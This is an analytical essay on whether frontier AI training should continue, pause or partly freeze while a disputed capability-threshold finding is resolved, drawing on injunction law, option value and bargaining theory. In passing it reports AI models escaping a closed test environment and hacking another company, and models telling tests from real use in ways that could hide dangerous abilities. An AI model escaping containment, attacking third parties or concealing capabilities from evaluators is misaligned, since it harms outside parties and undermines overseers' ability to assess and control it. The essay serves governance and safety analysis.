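# Whether frontier AI training continues or pauses while a threshold dispute is resolved

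## The three defaults and what a dispute is about

An interim rule for AI training determines what happens to a training run while people dispute whether the model has become dangerous. The dispute begins when testers report that a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, has reached a level of ability that triggers restrictions, and somebody objects. Until a person or body with authority decides who is right, training must continue, stop, or continue in part, and the parties can agree in advance which it will be. The question is already practical. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work on its model Astra because, as it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it could not rule out a critical ability to mount cyberattacks.

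A *threshold finding* is a formal statement that a model has reached such a level, or that nobody can show it has not. The *interim period* is the time between a disputed threshold finding and the final ruling on it.

### What a training run is

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. Training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages, two of which matter most here. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound to give it broad knowledge. This takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model. Much of it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the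 developers' software adjusts it according to its scores. A computer can check answers in mathematics and programming, so RL in these fields needs little human marking.

According to the same report, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when in use, and less from size alone. So a rule that stopped only pretraining would miss much of what makes models more capable, and a threshold finding may well arrive when pretraining is long over and RL is well under way.

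Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during a run. Training can later resume from a checkpoint, so stopping a run does not mean losing it. Stopping is also quick. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI can cut off a model's output in its research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. But checkpoints also create two problems. By the time testers report on a checkpoint, the live run may have moved well past it. And anyone who holds a copy of a checkpoint and has enough chips can use the model or train it further, whatever has happened to the original run.

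### What a threshold is

A capability threshold specifies an ability that a developer or regulator considers dangerous, and what follows if a model has it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's published policy on severe risks, has two levels for cyber capability. A model at the lower level, High, needs strong safeguards before release. A model reaches the upper level, Critical, if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI has committed to halting further development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards.

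Regulators have often preferred to count computation instead. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known figures: the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train, and a US executive order set a reporting requirement at 10<sup>26</sup>. An operation count leaves comparatively little to argue about, but it is only a proxy for what the model can do.

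Developers have to infer a model's capability from tests in several steps, and people can disagree at each one. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can accept them or order deeper investigation, such as attacks by human experts or studies by outside evaluators. The group then makes what the framework calls a holistic judgment on all the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the group's recommendations.

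### How a finding comes to be disputed

Some disputes are about the test itself. The model's training data may have included the questions or close relatives of them, which is called contamination and makes the model look more capable than it is. OpenAI worried about this with a public benchmark of hacking skill on which its model scored 100%, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, as *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. Tests can also make a model look less capable than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could hide a dangerous ability. The report also says that tests tend to overstate practical usefulness, while OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound because better tools and techniques may draw more out of the model later. Both can be right, so either side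 of a dispute can have a good reason to distrust the score.

In other disputes the parties accept the test but disagree about what the result shows. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it classed as High in cyber capability, without certain safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's position that these safeguards applied only to models that could also operate independently for long periods, and that this one had shown no such ability. But OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, replied that the company could not prove that the model lacked this ability, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous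 work. OpenAI also called the wording of its own framework "ambiguous" on whether the safeguards depended on autonomy at all, but a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode disagreed that it was ambiguous.

People can agree on the facts and still disagree about what a threshold means. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Several outside experts concluded that the models had reached Critical. OpenAI did not say directly whether they had, and pointed to a review in progress. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, reported that one of the critics, the Midas Project's founder, conceded that the text was open to interpretation, because the threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels" and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have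 been severe enough to count. A stated purpose for the threshold would help in such a case, because an arbiter could ask which reading serves that purpose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a rating of company policies, gave OpenAI 20% for defining its risk tolerance, partly because the company had not explicitly linked its thresholds to any stated amount of harm.

Whether more time helps depends on the kind of dispute. A fresh, uncontaminated test can settle whether a score was real, but testing can't settle what "all severity levels" means. Someone with the authority to interpret the text has to decide that, which might take an afternoon but might never happen without a deadline.

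### The three defaults

Under the *continue default*, training continues during the interim period unless someone with authority stops it. Under an *interim halt*, the finding automatically stops training until the ruling. Under a *partial freeze*, activities that add capability or exposure stop, but testing, safety work and work under stricter security continue.

| Activity | Continue default | Interim halt | Partial freeze |
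|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Goes on | Stops; engineers save a checkpoint | Stops, except small test runs under stricter security |
| RL | Goes on | Stops | Stops where it adds capability; safety training goes on within limits |
| Evaluation | Goes on, with newer checkpoints as they appear | Goes on, with the saved checkpoint only | Goes on, with first call on secure facilities |
| Internal use | Goes on | Stops | Only for testing and safety work, in isolated systems |
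| Public release | Follows the ordinary release rules | Stops | Stops |
| Copying of the weights | Follows the ordinary security rules | Stops, except for a sealed backup and a copy for the evaluators | Only to sites that meet the stricter standard |

Strictly, the first two defaults concern only training. The drafters of a rule still have to make the choices in the lower rows of the table, and they would be unwise to leave them open. A halt that stops training but lets the laboratory's own staff keep using the model leaves most of the immediate danger in place if the finding is correct. Public release needs the most care, at least when it means publishing the weights for download, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

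*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) gives the fullest early account of what a pause should cover. Under its scheme, a developer whose model fails a dangerous-capability test would stop all training of that model, including fine-tuning and RL from human feedback (RL in which people's preferences supply the score). The developer would also hold back deployment, restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. Meanwhile it would contain the model, analyse why it failed, make it safer and add controls. But the proposed methods for making the model safer include fine-tuning and RL from human feedback, which the developer is also supposed to stop. In practice, the scheme is therefore closer to a partial freeze than to an interim halt.

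Alaga and Schuett note that some safety techniques also make models more capable, so a laboratory could go on improving its model in the name of safety. They suggest limiting the data and computing power available for such work and capping the capability gain it may produce. Without such a cap, a partial freeze is hard to tell from the continue default, at least when a laboratory describes its work skilfully.

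An interim halt does not stop all progress. Researchers can keep inventing better training methods while the run is stopped, and the improvements may arrive all at once when it restarts. Alaga and Schuett relay the advice that developers should plan other projects to keep the chips in use. This is sensible, but the halt achieves little if the other project is a sister model. They propose extending the pause to "similar" models, but leave others to define the word.

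The continue default avoids these problems of definition, but if training goes on for the whole interim period, the arbiters will rule on a checkpoint that the laboratory has long since surpassed. A ruling that the old checkpoint fell just short of the threshold would then provide little information about the laboratory's current model.

### The other parts of an interim rule

Someone must have the power to trigger the default, which could be the developer, an auditor, a regulator or, in a joint project, a standing panel. The choice affects how much others will trust the trigger. Alaga and Schuett worry about misuse, since developers who have fallen behind might want a pause to catch up, and leaders might dishonestly trigger one to hold back their rivals. They hope that transparent testing and whistleblower protection would make this risky.

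A narrow rule might let only the developer contest a finding, while a wide one might extend that power to any member of a joint project or even to outside groups. Those with this power should also be able to contest the absence of a finding, as the company's critics did in the two OpenAI disputes. A rule whose clock starts only when testers report a crossing would have given those critics nothing to contest.

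The time limit for the ruling could run from the finding, the objection, or the date the laboratory hands over the evidence. If the limit passes without a ruling, the *expiry rule* determines whether training resumes, training stops, or the existing default continues. If the default continues, the limit is little more than a target. The other two outcomes can immediately reverse the parties' positions. An interim halt that lapses on day 90 is therefore very different from one that lasts until somebody rules, even though both have the same effect at first.

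Finally, someone may have the power to lift the default early, once the developer has met the conditions for resuming, or to override it in an emergency. Alaga and Schuett consider leaving the decision to resume to each developer, a vote of all developers, an auditor or a regulator. They also suggest that the bar for resuming might be higher than the bar for stopping, so that a model that narrowly failed a test would need to do more than narrowly pass it.

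### The default and the standard of proof

The default determines what happens to training while a dispute is pending. It is easily confused with the standard of proof, which determines how strong the evidence must be for a ruling. Criminal law makes a similar distinction, since whether a defendant spends the months before trial in a cell or at home is a question about bail, separate from how sure the jury must be.

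Any interim default can be combined with any standard of evidence. If a rule halts training during a dispute but makes restrictions permanent only when the evidence of a crossing is strong, every finding interrupts work but few end it. If the rule instead lets training continue and requires less evidence for permanent restrictions, work rarely stops at once but often stops in the end. Someone who wants more caution can ask for an interim halt or a lower standard of evidence, and people who argue about "precaution" without specifying which are quite likely to talk past each other.

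The two are still connected, because testers need their own standard for reporting a crossing, and it can be much lower than the standard for the ruling. In *GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026), the safety report for that model, OpenAI treated the model as High in cyber capability while stating that it had no definitive evidence of a crossing. A lower standard for findings brings the default into force more often, so the choice of default matters more. A rule that halts training in the interim whenever a crossing can't be ruled out is severe, even if the final ruling is fair to the developer.

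### The joint laboratory

A hypothetical case makes the defaults easier to compare. Four states, A, B, C and D, jointly own and run an AI laboratory. Its current model has finished pretraining and is partway through RL. A standing panel of testers reports that a recent checkpoint has crossed the laboratory's threshold for cyber capability, which is worded much like OpenAI's definition of Critical. State D contests the finding. The dispute goes to arbiters whom all four states have agreed to accept, and everyone expects a ruling in 90 days.

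D can make any of the usual arguments: that the panel's hacking tasks had leaked into the training data, that success on those tasks does not carry over to real networks, or that the systems the model broke into were not "hardened" as the agreement uses the term. D and the panel may both sincerely believe they are right.

Under a continue default, RL goes on the next morning, and A, B and C have to persuade someone with authority to stop it. Under an interim halt, the run stops at its last checkpoint, and D has to make the case for resuming. A partial freeze also stops the main run, but the panel keeps testing and the safety team keeps working in isolated systems, though there will probably be arguments with D about which experiments count as safety work. If the arbiters haven't ruled after 90 days, the expiry rule, whose terms all four states have known since the first day, determines whether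 the run's status changes.

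## Decision theory: weighing a wrong pause against a wrong continuation

Either default the four states choose for their laboratory will sometimes be wrong. If training continues and the panel was right, the laboratory spends 90 days making a dangerous model more capable. If training stops and D was right, the states lose 90 days unnecessarily. They can't eliminate both risks, but they can compare them. Judges have made similar comparisons for at least two centuries when asked to forbid an act before trial.

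### The formula for interim orders

In American law, such an order is a preliminary injunction, which binds a party until the court decides the case. Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, sees the injunction's main function as keeping the court's later choices open. If the defendant discloses a trade secret or exports a disputed painting before the trial ends, a judgment for the plaintiff comes too late to do much good.

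In 1978 the legal scholar John Leubsdorf proposed that judges should grant an injunction when doing so would minimise the expected amount of irreparable, legally unjustified harm. Brooks (2023) rejects this view in *Rethinking Preliminary Remedies* but says it became the near-consensus among American scholars. Posner (1986) turned the proposal into a formula in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*. A struggling maker of surgical staplers had dropped its distributor, and the court had to decide whether the contract should stay in force until trial. Posner reasoned that a judge can err by refusing an injunction to a plaintiff who later wins or by granting one to a plaintiff who later loses. Under his formula, the judge multiplies the harm from each mistake by its probability and chooses the option with the lower expected harm.

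The same steps work for a training run. Let *p* be the chance that the threshold finding is right, *C* the harm of continuing if it is right, and *H* the harm of halting if it is wrong. Continuing then has an expected loss of *p* × *C*, and halting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *H*. So the run should halt when

*p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

or, after rearrangement, when *p* is greater than *H* / (*C* + *H*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is one half. If a wrong continuation is five times as bad as a wrong halt, the cutoff falls to one sixth, and halting is the better choice even though the finding is probably mistaken.

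Only irreparable harm counts, and Posner's case shows that whether harm is irreparable depends heavily on circumstances. The distributor stood to lose money, which a court can normally make good with damages, but the supplier was close to bankruptcy and might never have paid. The distributor had posted a $5 million bond to cover the supplier's losses from the injunction, which made much of that harm repairable. The four states could do the same by promising to compensate D for a mistaken halt. But two legal scholars whom Brooks cites, Ofer Grosskopf and Barak Medina, point out that compensation usually just moves a loss to somebody else. The chips would still stand idle for 90 days, whoever bore the loss. A compensation promise would make a halt fairer to D, but states that want the best rule for the group should still count the wasted time in *H*.

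*C* should include only the extra danger from further training and use, because harm that would occur under either default cancels out. For example, the disputed checkpoint already exists, so thieves could steal it during a pause too.

Posner's *p* is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. That is reasonable for a court, but a model does not become harmless because arbiters clear it. Suppose lawyers expect D to win on the meaning of "hardened", while testers think the model can probably break into real networks. The danger during the interim period depends on whether the model can break in. In the calculations below, a finding is therefore "right" if the model has the dangerous ability.

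American courts do not all follow the formula. Posner offered it to summarize the existing test, not to replace it, and a concurring judge in the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance* noted that Posner's own court had since reaffirmed the traditional standards. *Preliminary Injunctions in Public Law* (Lynch, 2023) describes how several appeals courts made injunctions harder to get after a 2008 Supreme Court decision.

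The formula also drew an immediate practical objection from Judge Luther Swygert, who complained in his dissent in the stapler case that the majority never put a number on any of the variables and that nobody could. The remedies scholar Douglas Laycock, whom Bray quotes, goes further, arguing that each variable stands for a range of possible developments whose probabilities keep changing, so no single number could represent it even in theory. Laycock still finds the formula helpful for showing how the factors relate, and that is probably the right way to use it here too. States that draft an interim rule in advance have more time than a judge with an urgent motion, and they only need to know roughly which side of a cutoff they are likely to be on.

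### A worked example

The following losses are invented, in arbitrary units, to show how the comparison works with three defaults.

| Default | Loss if the finding is right | Loss if the finding is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0 |
| Partial freeze | 25 | 8 |
| Interim halt | 0 | 20 |

Suppose *p* is 0.3. Continuing has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, and the halt has an expected loss of 0.7 × 20 = 14. The partial freeze has a slightly lower expected loss than the halt, at 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 8 = 13.1.

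Continuing and the partial freeze have equal expected losses when 100*p* = 25*p* + 8(1 − *p*), or *p* is about 0.10. The partial freeze and the halt have equal expected losses when 25*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 20(1 − *p*), or *p* is about 0.32. So continuing is best when *p* is below about 0.10, the partial freeze when it is between about 0.10 and 0.32, and the halt when it is above about 0.32.

A small error in *p* near a cutoff doesn't matter much. At 0.3, the halt is only 0.9 units worse than the freeze. Large errors matter more, and wrongly continuing adds more expected loss than wrongly halting. Continuing when *p* is really 0.5 has an expected loss of 50, compared with 10 for the halt. Halting when *p* is really 0.05 has an expected loss of 19, compared with 5 for continuing.

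The cutoffs depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Continue is best below | Halt is best above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Freeze leaves a loss of 10 if the finding is right | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Freeze leaves a loss of 40 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Freeze leaves a loss of 60 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Freeze costs 4 if the finding is wrong | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Freeze costs 12 if the finding is wrong | 0.14 | 0.24 |
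| Halt and freeze both cost three times as much if the finding is wrong | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Continuing and freeze both cost ten times as much if the finding is right | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The partial freeze is the best choice when *p* is between the two cutoffs. Whether it is worth having depends mostly on how much of the danger it leaves. If it leaves 10%, it is the best choice across almost half of all possible values of *p*. If it leaves 60%, it is never strictly the best. In general, a partial freeze is best somewhere only if the share of the danger it leaves and the share of the halt's cost it incurs add up to less than 100%. In the original example, these shares are 25% and 40%.

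So the limits on safety work matter. If a laboratory passed off enough ordinary RL as safety training to raise the remaining danger from 25 to 60, then for any value of *p*, one of the simpler defaults would be at least as good for the states as the partial freeze.

The loss figures are at least as uncertain as *p*. Lichtman (2002), in *Uncertainty and the Standard for Preliminary Relief*, objects that courts following the usual approach correct for uncertainty about who will win by using estimates of harm that are just as uncertain. For a single choice, the average loss is enough, provided the size of the harm is unrelated to whether the finding is right. But that average can depend heavily on the chance of a very large loss. The 100 in the example might represent a nine-in-ten chance of losing 10 and a one-in-ten chance of losing 910. If the chance of the large loss is really one in a hundred,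 the average drops to 19, and the cutoff between continuing and halting rises from 0.17 to 0.51. Two people who agree about the test results and about how bad a catastrophe would be could therefore still disagree about halting because they differ on how likely the large loss is.

Legal scholars disagree about which estimate deserves more trust. Lichtman (2007), in *Irreparable Benefits*, thinks judges should rely on their prediction of who will win, since they are good at evaluating arguments and evidence, and irreparable harms are hard to quantify almost by definition. Bray thinks they should rely on it less when the aim is to keep options open, because early in a case the record is thin, the central issue may shift, and a judge who has announced a first impression tends to stick to it. Bray would use the prediction mainly as a filter, requiring a plaintiff to raise a serious question before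 the court weighs the harms.

In a threshold dispute, Bray's filter seems the better model, because the parties may not need to agree on *p*. With the original figures, someone who puts *p* at 0.4 and someone who puts it at 0.9 should both choose a halt. Disagreement affects the choice among people who put *p* at 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4, all of whom think the finding is probably wrong.

### Option value

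The example so far assumes that a correct ruling arrives after 90 days. Without that assumption, the halt could not be given a loss of zero whenever the finding is right, because the states might later restart a dangerous run. Economists' theory of the value of waiting for information shows how much this assumption matters.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed the concept of quasi-option value for decisions about wild land, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. An owner who leaves a valley alone can still develop it later, but flooding it for a reservoir is irreversible. If the owner expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, that is an extra reason to wait, which a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information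 gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and this is the *option value* of the continue-or-halt decision.

A two-period example, again with invented figures, illustrates this. In the first period, the laboratory either continues or halts, and the probability *p* that the finding is right is 0.3. If it continues and the finding is right, the full loss of 100 becomes unavoidable. Halting causes a loss of 20 if the finding is wrong, which is an expected loss of 14. In the second period, after the ruling, a halted laboratory either resumes training or abandons the model. Resuming causes the same loss of 100 if the finding was right, while abandoning the model causes a further loss of 100 if it was harmless.

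| Choice in the first period | Quality of the ruling | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Makes no difference | 30 |
| Halt | No new information | 14 + 30 = 44 |
| Halt | Right 8 times in 10 | 14 + 20 = 34 |
| Halt | Right 9 times in 10 | 14 + 10 = 24 |
| Halt | Always right | 14 |

If the ruling contains no new information, the states face the same choice after the halt as before it. They resume, because resuming has an expected loss of 30 and abandoning the model has one of 70. The halt has then only postponed the danger and added an expected loss of 14, for a total of 44. A perfect ruling reduces the total to 14, so the option value is 30. The option value falls to 20 if the ruling is right 9 times in 10, and to 10 if it is right 8 times in 10. An option value of 10 is less than the halt's expected loss of 14, so in that case the states would do better to continue.

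In this example, a halt breaks even when the ruling is right 84% of the time. So a halt has little benefit if nobody runs better tests during it, however dangerous the model may be. The same is true if the arbiters never rule, because the states then restart or abandon the run knowing no more than they did at the start. An interim halt therefore needs people, computing power and secure facilities for evaluation, and the states should arrange these before the dispute begins.

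The example also assumes that all the harm becomes unavoidable as soon as training continues. Suppose instead that only 30 of the 100 becomes permanent before the ruling, and that the laboratory can avoid the rest by stopping then. With a perfect ruling, continuing now has an expected loss of 0.3 × 30 = 9, which is less than the halt's 14. Halting is better only if at least 47 of the 100 would become permanent in those 90 days.

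Brooks builds a test around this point. An effect "accrues" once nobody can reverse it, which may be well before anybody feels it. The judge estimates what share of each option's effects will accrue before the final decision, and those shares replace the harms in Posner's formula. In Brooks's main example, a prisoner asks for a stay of execution, and the judge sees a 40% chance of eventually finding the execution unconstitutional. All the effects of an execution accrue at once, but perhaps 5% of the effects of a one-year stay accrue during that year. The judge compares 0.4 × 100%, or 0.40, with 0.6 × 5%, or 0.03, and so should grant the stay.

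Brooks argues that a judge should not consider the size of the harms at the preliminary stage, because legislators already weighed them in writing the law and a judge who weighs them again is replacing the law with a personal view of good policy. This is a serious argument about judges, and it would apply fairly well to arbiters interpreting an agreement that the states have already made. It doesn't help the states themselves, because they are the legislators in this case and nobody has weighed the harms for them. Brooks's test also treats the two possible errors as equally bad, which few people would accept if one error is a lost quarter and the other is a cyberattack on many well-defended critical systems.

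Brooks's idea of accrual is still useful because it shows when irreversibility should make no difference. In an Illinois case, neighbours wanted a court to remove a 575-pound bear named Yogi from a man's property. The danger to the neighbours accrued steadily while the bear stayed, and the owner's loss of its company accrued steadily while it was away. Whichever way the court first ruled, if it changed its mind a tenth of the way through, it could still secure about nine tenths of the benefit of the other outcome. Keeping options open therefore favoured neither side, and Brooks thought the judge should have asked only who was probably right.

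Some AI risks are like this. The risk that thieves steal the weights, for example, accrues month by month, and so does the time lost to a halt. If that is the main worry, the case for halting has to rest on the size of the harm. A single irreversible event, such as publication of the weights, is closer to the execution.

### When both mistakes are permanent

People who want an interim halt often argue that a catastrophe is irreversible, while a pause is only a delay. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quoted by Brooks, warns that lawyers use "irreparable" both for the loss of later choices and for losses, such as a death, that are hard to value in money. An AI catastrophe would be irreparable in both senses. But a delay can also remove choices permanently, even if all the damage is financial.

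The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the harm it is meant to prevent. If a government makes firms buy equipment that has only one use, the firms can't recover the money if the danger turns out to be small. Waiting to impose the policy therefore has an option value, which a decision-maker has to weigh against the option value of preventing the harm. A halted laboratory might similarly fall permanently behind an outside rival.

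The rival gets ahead whether the finding is right or wrong, so a lost lead affects the calculation more than it may seem to at first. Take only the halt and continue defaults from the worked example, where the cutoff was 0.17, and suppose that a rival's lasting lead would be a loss of 30 for the four states. If they count this loss only when the finding is wrong, as Posner's formula would suggest, the loss from a mistaken halt is 50 and the cutoff rises to 0.33. If they also count the loss of 30 when the finding is right, the cutoff rises to 0.42. The assumption that a correct halt causes no loss is reasonable for two companies in court, but false in a race with a rival the order does not bind.

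The best reply is that a 90-day delay rarely settles a race for good. If the delay has only a one-in-ten chance of producing a lasting lead, the expected loss from that lead is 3 and the cutoff is about 0.19, close to where it started. So the argument depends on how quickly a laboratory can catch up, which is an empirical question. Defenders of a halt can add that the rival's lead is a reason to bring the rival under the same rule, but this doesn't help in a dispute that has already begun.

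Lichtman offers a different argument for symmetry. A mistaken order harms one party, but it may also give the other an undeserved gain that no court can take back. Lichtman would count both, since both depart from what the parties deserve under the final judgment. For training, this means halting when *p* × (harm of continuing + the developer's undeserved gain) exceeds (1 − *p*) × (harm of halting + the rivals' undeserved gain). A developer that wrongly continues may keep methods it learned from the run, and rivals may keep customers or staff they won during a wrong halt.

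Ben-Shahar (2007), in *Against Irreparable Benefits*, replies that this counts the same thing twice, because a harm is by definition a forgone benefit. If a patent holder earns $100 with an injunction and $40 without one, and a competitor earns nothing with it and $25 without it, then refusing the injunction harms the patent holder by $60 and granting it harms the competitor by $25. Those two figures already include what each party would gain from the ruling it prefers.

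With Ben-Shahar's figures, Posner's formula favours an injunction if the patent holder has more than a 29% chance of winning. If the judge also counts the gains, both sides of the comparison contain $85 and the cutoff rises to 50%. Lichtman accepts that the terms would cancel in such a case, but says that equal sums of money need not have equal social effects. For instance, an infringer's undeserved profit weakens the incentive to invent, and this effect is separate from the patent holder's loss.

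Ben-Shahar's argument is stronger, at least on how to count harms. The states should list every change that a halt would cause and count each one once. If a rival's lead matters only because the laboratory falls behind, the two are the same loss and should not be counted separately. If the rival is also less careful, the added danger to everyone else is a separate harm, which Posner's formula covers by adding harm to third parties to whichever side it falls on. Ben-Shahar also notes that parties can reduce a harm they see coming. The competitor might develop a product that doesn't infringe and earn $15 from it, so that the injunction costs it only $10. Similarly, a laboratory that has other work ready for its chips loses less from a halt than the cost of leaving them idle. Lichtman's point about incentives still holds, however, because a party that can keep what it gains during a dispute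 has a reason to prolong it.

### Learning by continuing

The option-value argument has another gap. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stresses that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time whether or not the owner develops the land. If people can learn only by developing the land, they gain no information by waiting.

Bray finds the same problem in lawsuits against new government rules. The plaintiff predicts disaster and the agency predicts large benefits. A court that blocks the rule before it takes effect may never find out who was right. In a threshold dispute, later checkpoints could provide evidence that the saved checkpoint can't. They might show, for example, whether a high hacking score reflected skill that carries over to unfamiliar networks or familiarity with particular tasks.

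In the two-period example, suppose that 60 of the 100 becomes permanent during the interim period if training continues, but that evidence from newer checkpoints makes the ruling perfect. Continuing then has an expected loss of 0.3 × 60 = 18. If the arbiters have only the saved checkpoint and are right 8 times in 10, halting has an expected loss of 34. If they ruled perfectly from the saved checkpoint, halting would have an expected loss of 14, less than the 18 from continuing.

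Probably few real disputes are like this. Better tests of the saved checkpoint will often answer the question. Tests of a newer model may not show whether the checkpoint had the ability, because the newer model may have acquired it since. The evidence may also be the accident that the threshold was supposed to prevent. Where further training would be informative, the evaluators probably need only a short run in an isolated system rather than the laboratory's full programme.

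Bray gives judges similar advice. When a rule is new, a court can protect the plaintiff alone and let the rule apply to everyone else, so that evidence about its effects keeps coming in. Bray also favors putting fixed durations on more injunctions and having judges ask the parties for milestones that would justify ending or extending the order. The four states could likewise freeze the main run, allow a small test run, and specify in advance which results would lead them to tighten or relax the freeze after 30 days.

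The theory gives less guidance about how far such a freeze should go. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that some of the standard conclusions need modification when a landowner can develop any fraction of the land instead of all or none. A partial freeze is a choice of this kind. The value of waiting therefore doesn't establish that everything should wait, and the states have to ask how much permanent harm each activity risks in 90 days and what they would learn from it.

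## Bargaining theory and experiments: who gains from delay and what deadlines change

The calculations so far assumed that the arbiters rule after 90 days whatever the parties do. In practice, the parties can speed up or delay the ruling. The laboratory's staff hold most of the evidence, any of the four states can ask for more tests, and a state content with the interim default has no reason to hurry.

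### Who gains from another day

A party's *delay incentive* is what it gains from each further day of dispute, minus what it spends on disputing that day. Suppose training is worth 1 unit a day to state D, which contests the finding, and D spends 0.2 a day on lawyers, experts and diplomatic effort. (These units are invented and unrelated to the losses in the earlier tables.) If D is sure it will lose, it expects the ruling to end the training. When training continues by default during the dispute, each day without a ruling is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 to D, so D will prolong the dispute for as long as it can.

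If D is sure it will win, delay is worth nothing to it, because training will continue after the ruling too. D would still pay 0.2 a day for lawyers. More generally, if D puts its chance of losing at *q*, its delay incentive is *q* − 0.2, which is positive whenever *q* is above 0.2. D therefore gains more from delay when its case is weaker.

An interim halt reverses who gains from delay. Suppose state B also has a national laboratory, which competes with the joint one and gains 0.5 a day while the joint run is idle. Defending the finding costs B 0.2 a day. If B expects the arbiters to clear the model, it gains a net 0.3 from each further day of the halt. If B expects them to uphold the finding, it gains nothing from delay, since the run will stay stopped anyway. D now wants a quick ruling if its case is good, and has no reason to contest the finding if its case is hopeless.

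Letting training continue during a dispute therefore encourages weak objections to sound findings, while pausing it encourages slow defences of weak ones. The table shows each state's daily incentive to delay when it expects to lose.

| Default | State D | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Interim halt | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Partial freeze that preserves 30% of training's value to D | +0.1 | +0.15 |

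The last row shows that a compromise default may not make both states want a ruling. Let *s* be the share of training's value to D that the freeze preserves, and suppose that B's gain shrinks in proportion, to 0.5 × (1 − *s*). D wants a ruling only if *s* is below 0.2, and B only if *s* is above 0.6, so no freeze makes both want one. If *s* is between 0.2 and 0.6, both states would rather keep arguing.

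If both states consider the ruling a coin toss, each has only half as much to gain from delay, and both want a ruling under a freeze that preserves between 20% and 40% of training's value. Doubling the daily cost of the dispute to 0.4 has the same effect even when both expect to lose. The states could also hold B's national laboratory to a similar freeze during the dispute, which would remove B's gain from delay. B would probably resist this when the states negotiate the rule, but would find it hard to justify its objection.

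### What happens when time runs out

Under a continue default, a 90-day limit after which training halts caps D's gain at 90 × 0.8 = 72. But from day 91, B nets 0.3 a day from the halt, which gives it a reason to prolong the dispute. B may even help D use up the 90 days, since it loses 18 by taking part for that long and recovers this after 60 days of halt. The rule therefore needs a second limit after the first, or B may prolong the dispute instead of D. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar expiry rule, under which UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

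An interim halt could expire automatically after 90 days, as the 30-month stay on approving a disputed generic drug does in American law. Training would then resume, and B's gain would stop at 90 × 0.3 = 27. D would now benefit if the arbiters failed to rule in time. Even if D expected to lose the dispute, it could spend 18 to reach day 91 and recover the money in about 23 days of training. This is a poor arrangement if D also controls the evidence, because it could restart a dangerous run by being slow to cooperate.

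The default could instead tighten in steps. Suppose the laboratory gives up a third of the run's computing power after 30 days, another third after 60 and the rest after 90, and that the value of training to D falls in proportion. D then nets 24 in the first 30 days, 14 in the next 30 and 4 in the last 30, for a total of 42, compared with 72 under the sudden halt. No single date matters as much, although B begins to profit from delay after day 60 instead of day 90.

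None of these expiry rules produces a ruling. Passing the decision to a single arbiter might, if the arbiter has ten days and must decide on the evidence already filed. But a side that expects a friendlier hearing from the arbiter may stall to get one. The states can reduce this risk by agreeing on a list of arbiters in advance and drawing a name by lot on the day the limit passes.

### Bargaining over a settlement

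The parties can settle before the arbiters rule. D could accept extra safeguards, for example, or the other states could let a paused run resume on conditions. Whether training continues or pauses by default during the dispute affects the terms of any such deal, even if nobody delays.

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) analysed two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie. In one version, each player loses a fixed amount for every round without agreement. If the first proposer loses less per round than the other player, the first proposer gets the whole pie.

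For example, suppose one side loses 1 from each round of delay and the other loses 3. Whoever is proposing needs to offer the other side only what it could get in the next round, minus its loss from waiting. The side that loses less can therefore extract 3 on its turn, while the other can extract only 1. Each pair of rounds that the players look ahead shifts the split by 2 in favour of the side that loses less, and since there is no final round, that side ends up with everything. Both players foresee this, so they agree immediately. If the four states reasoned like this, they might settle in the first week on terms that still reflected D's ability to hold out for months.

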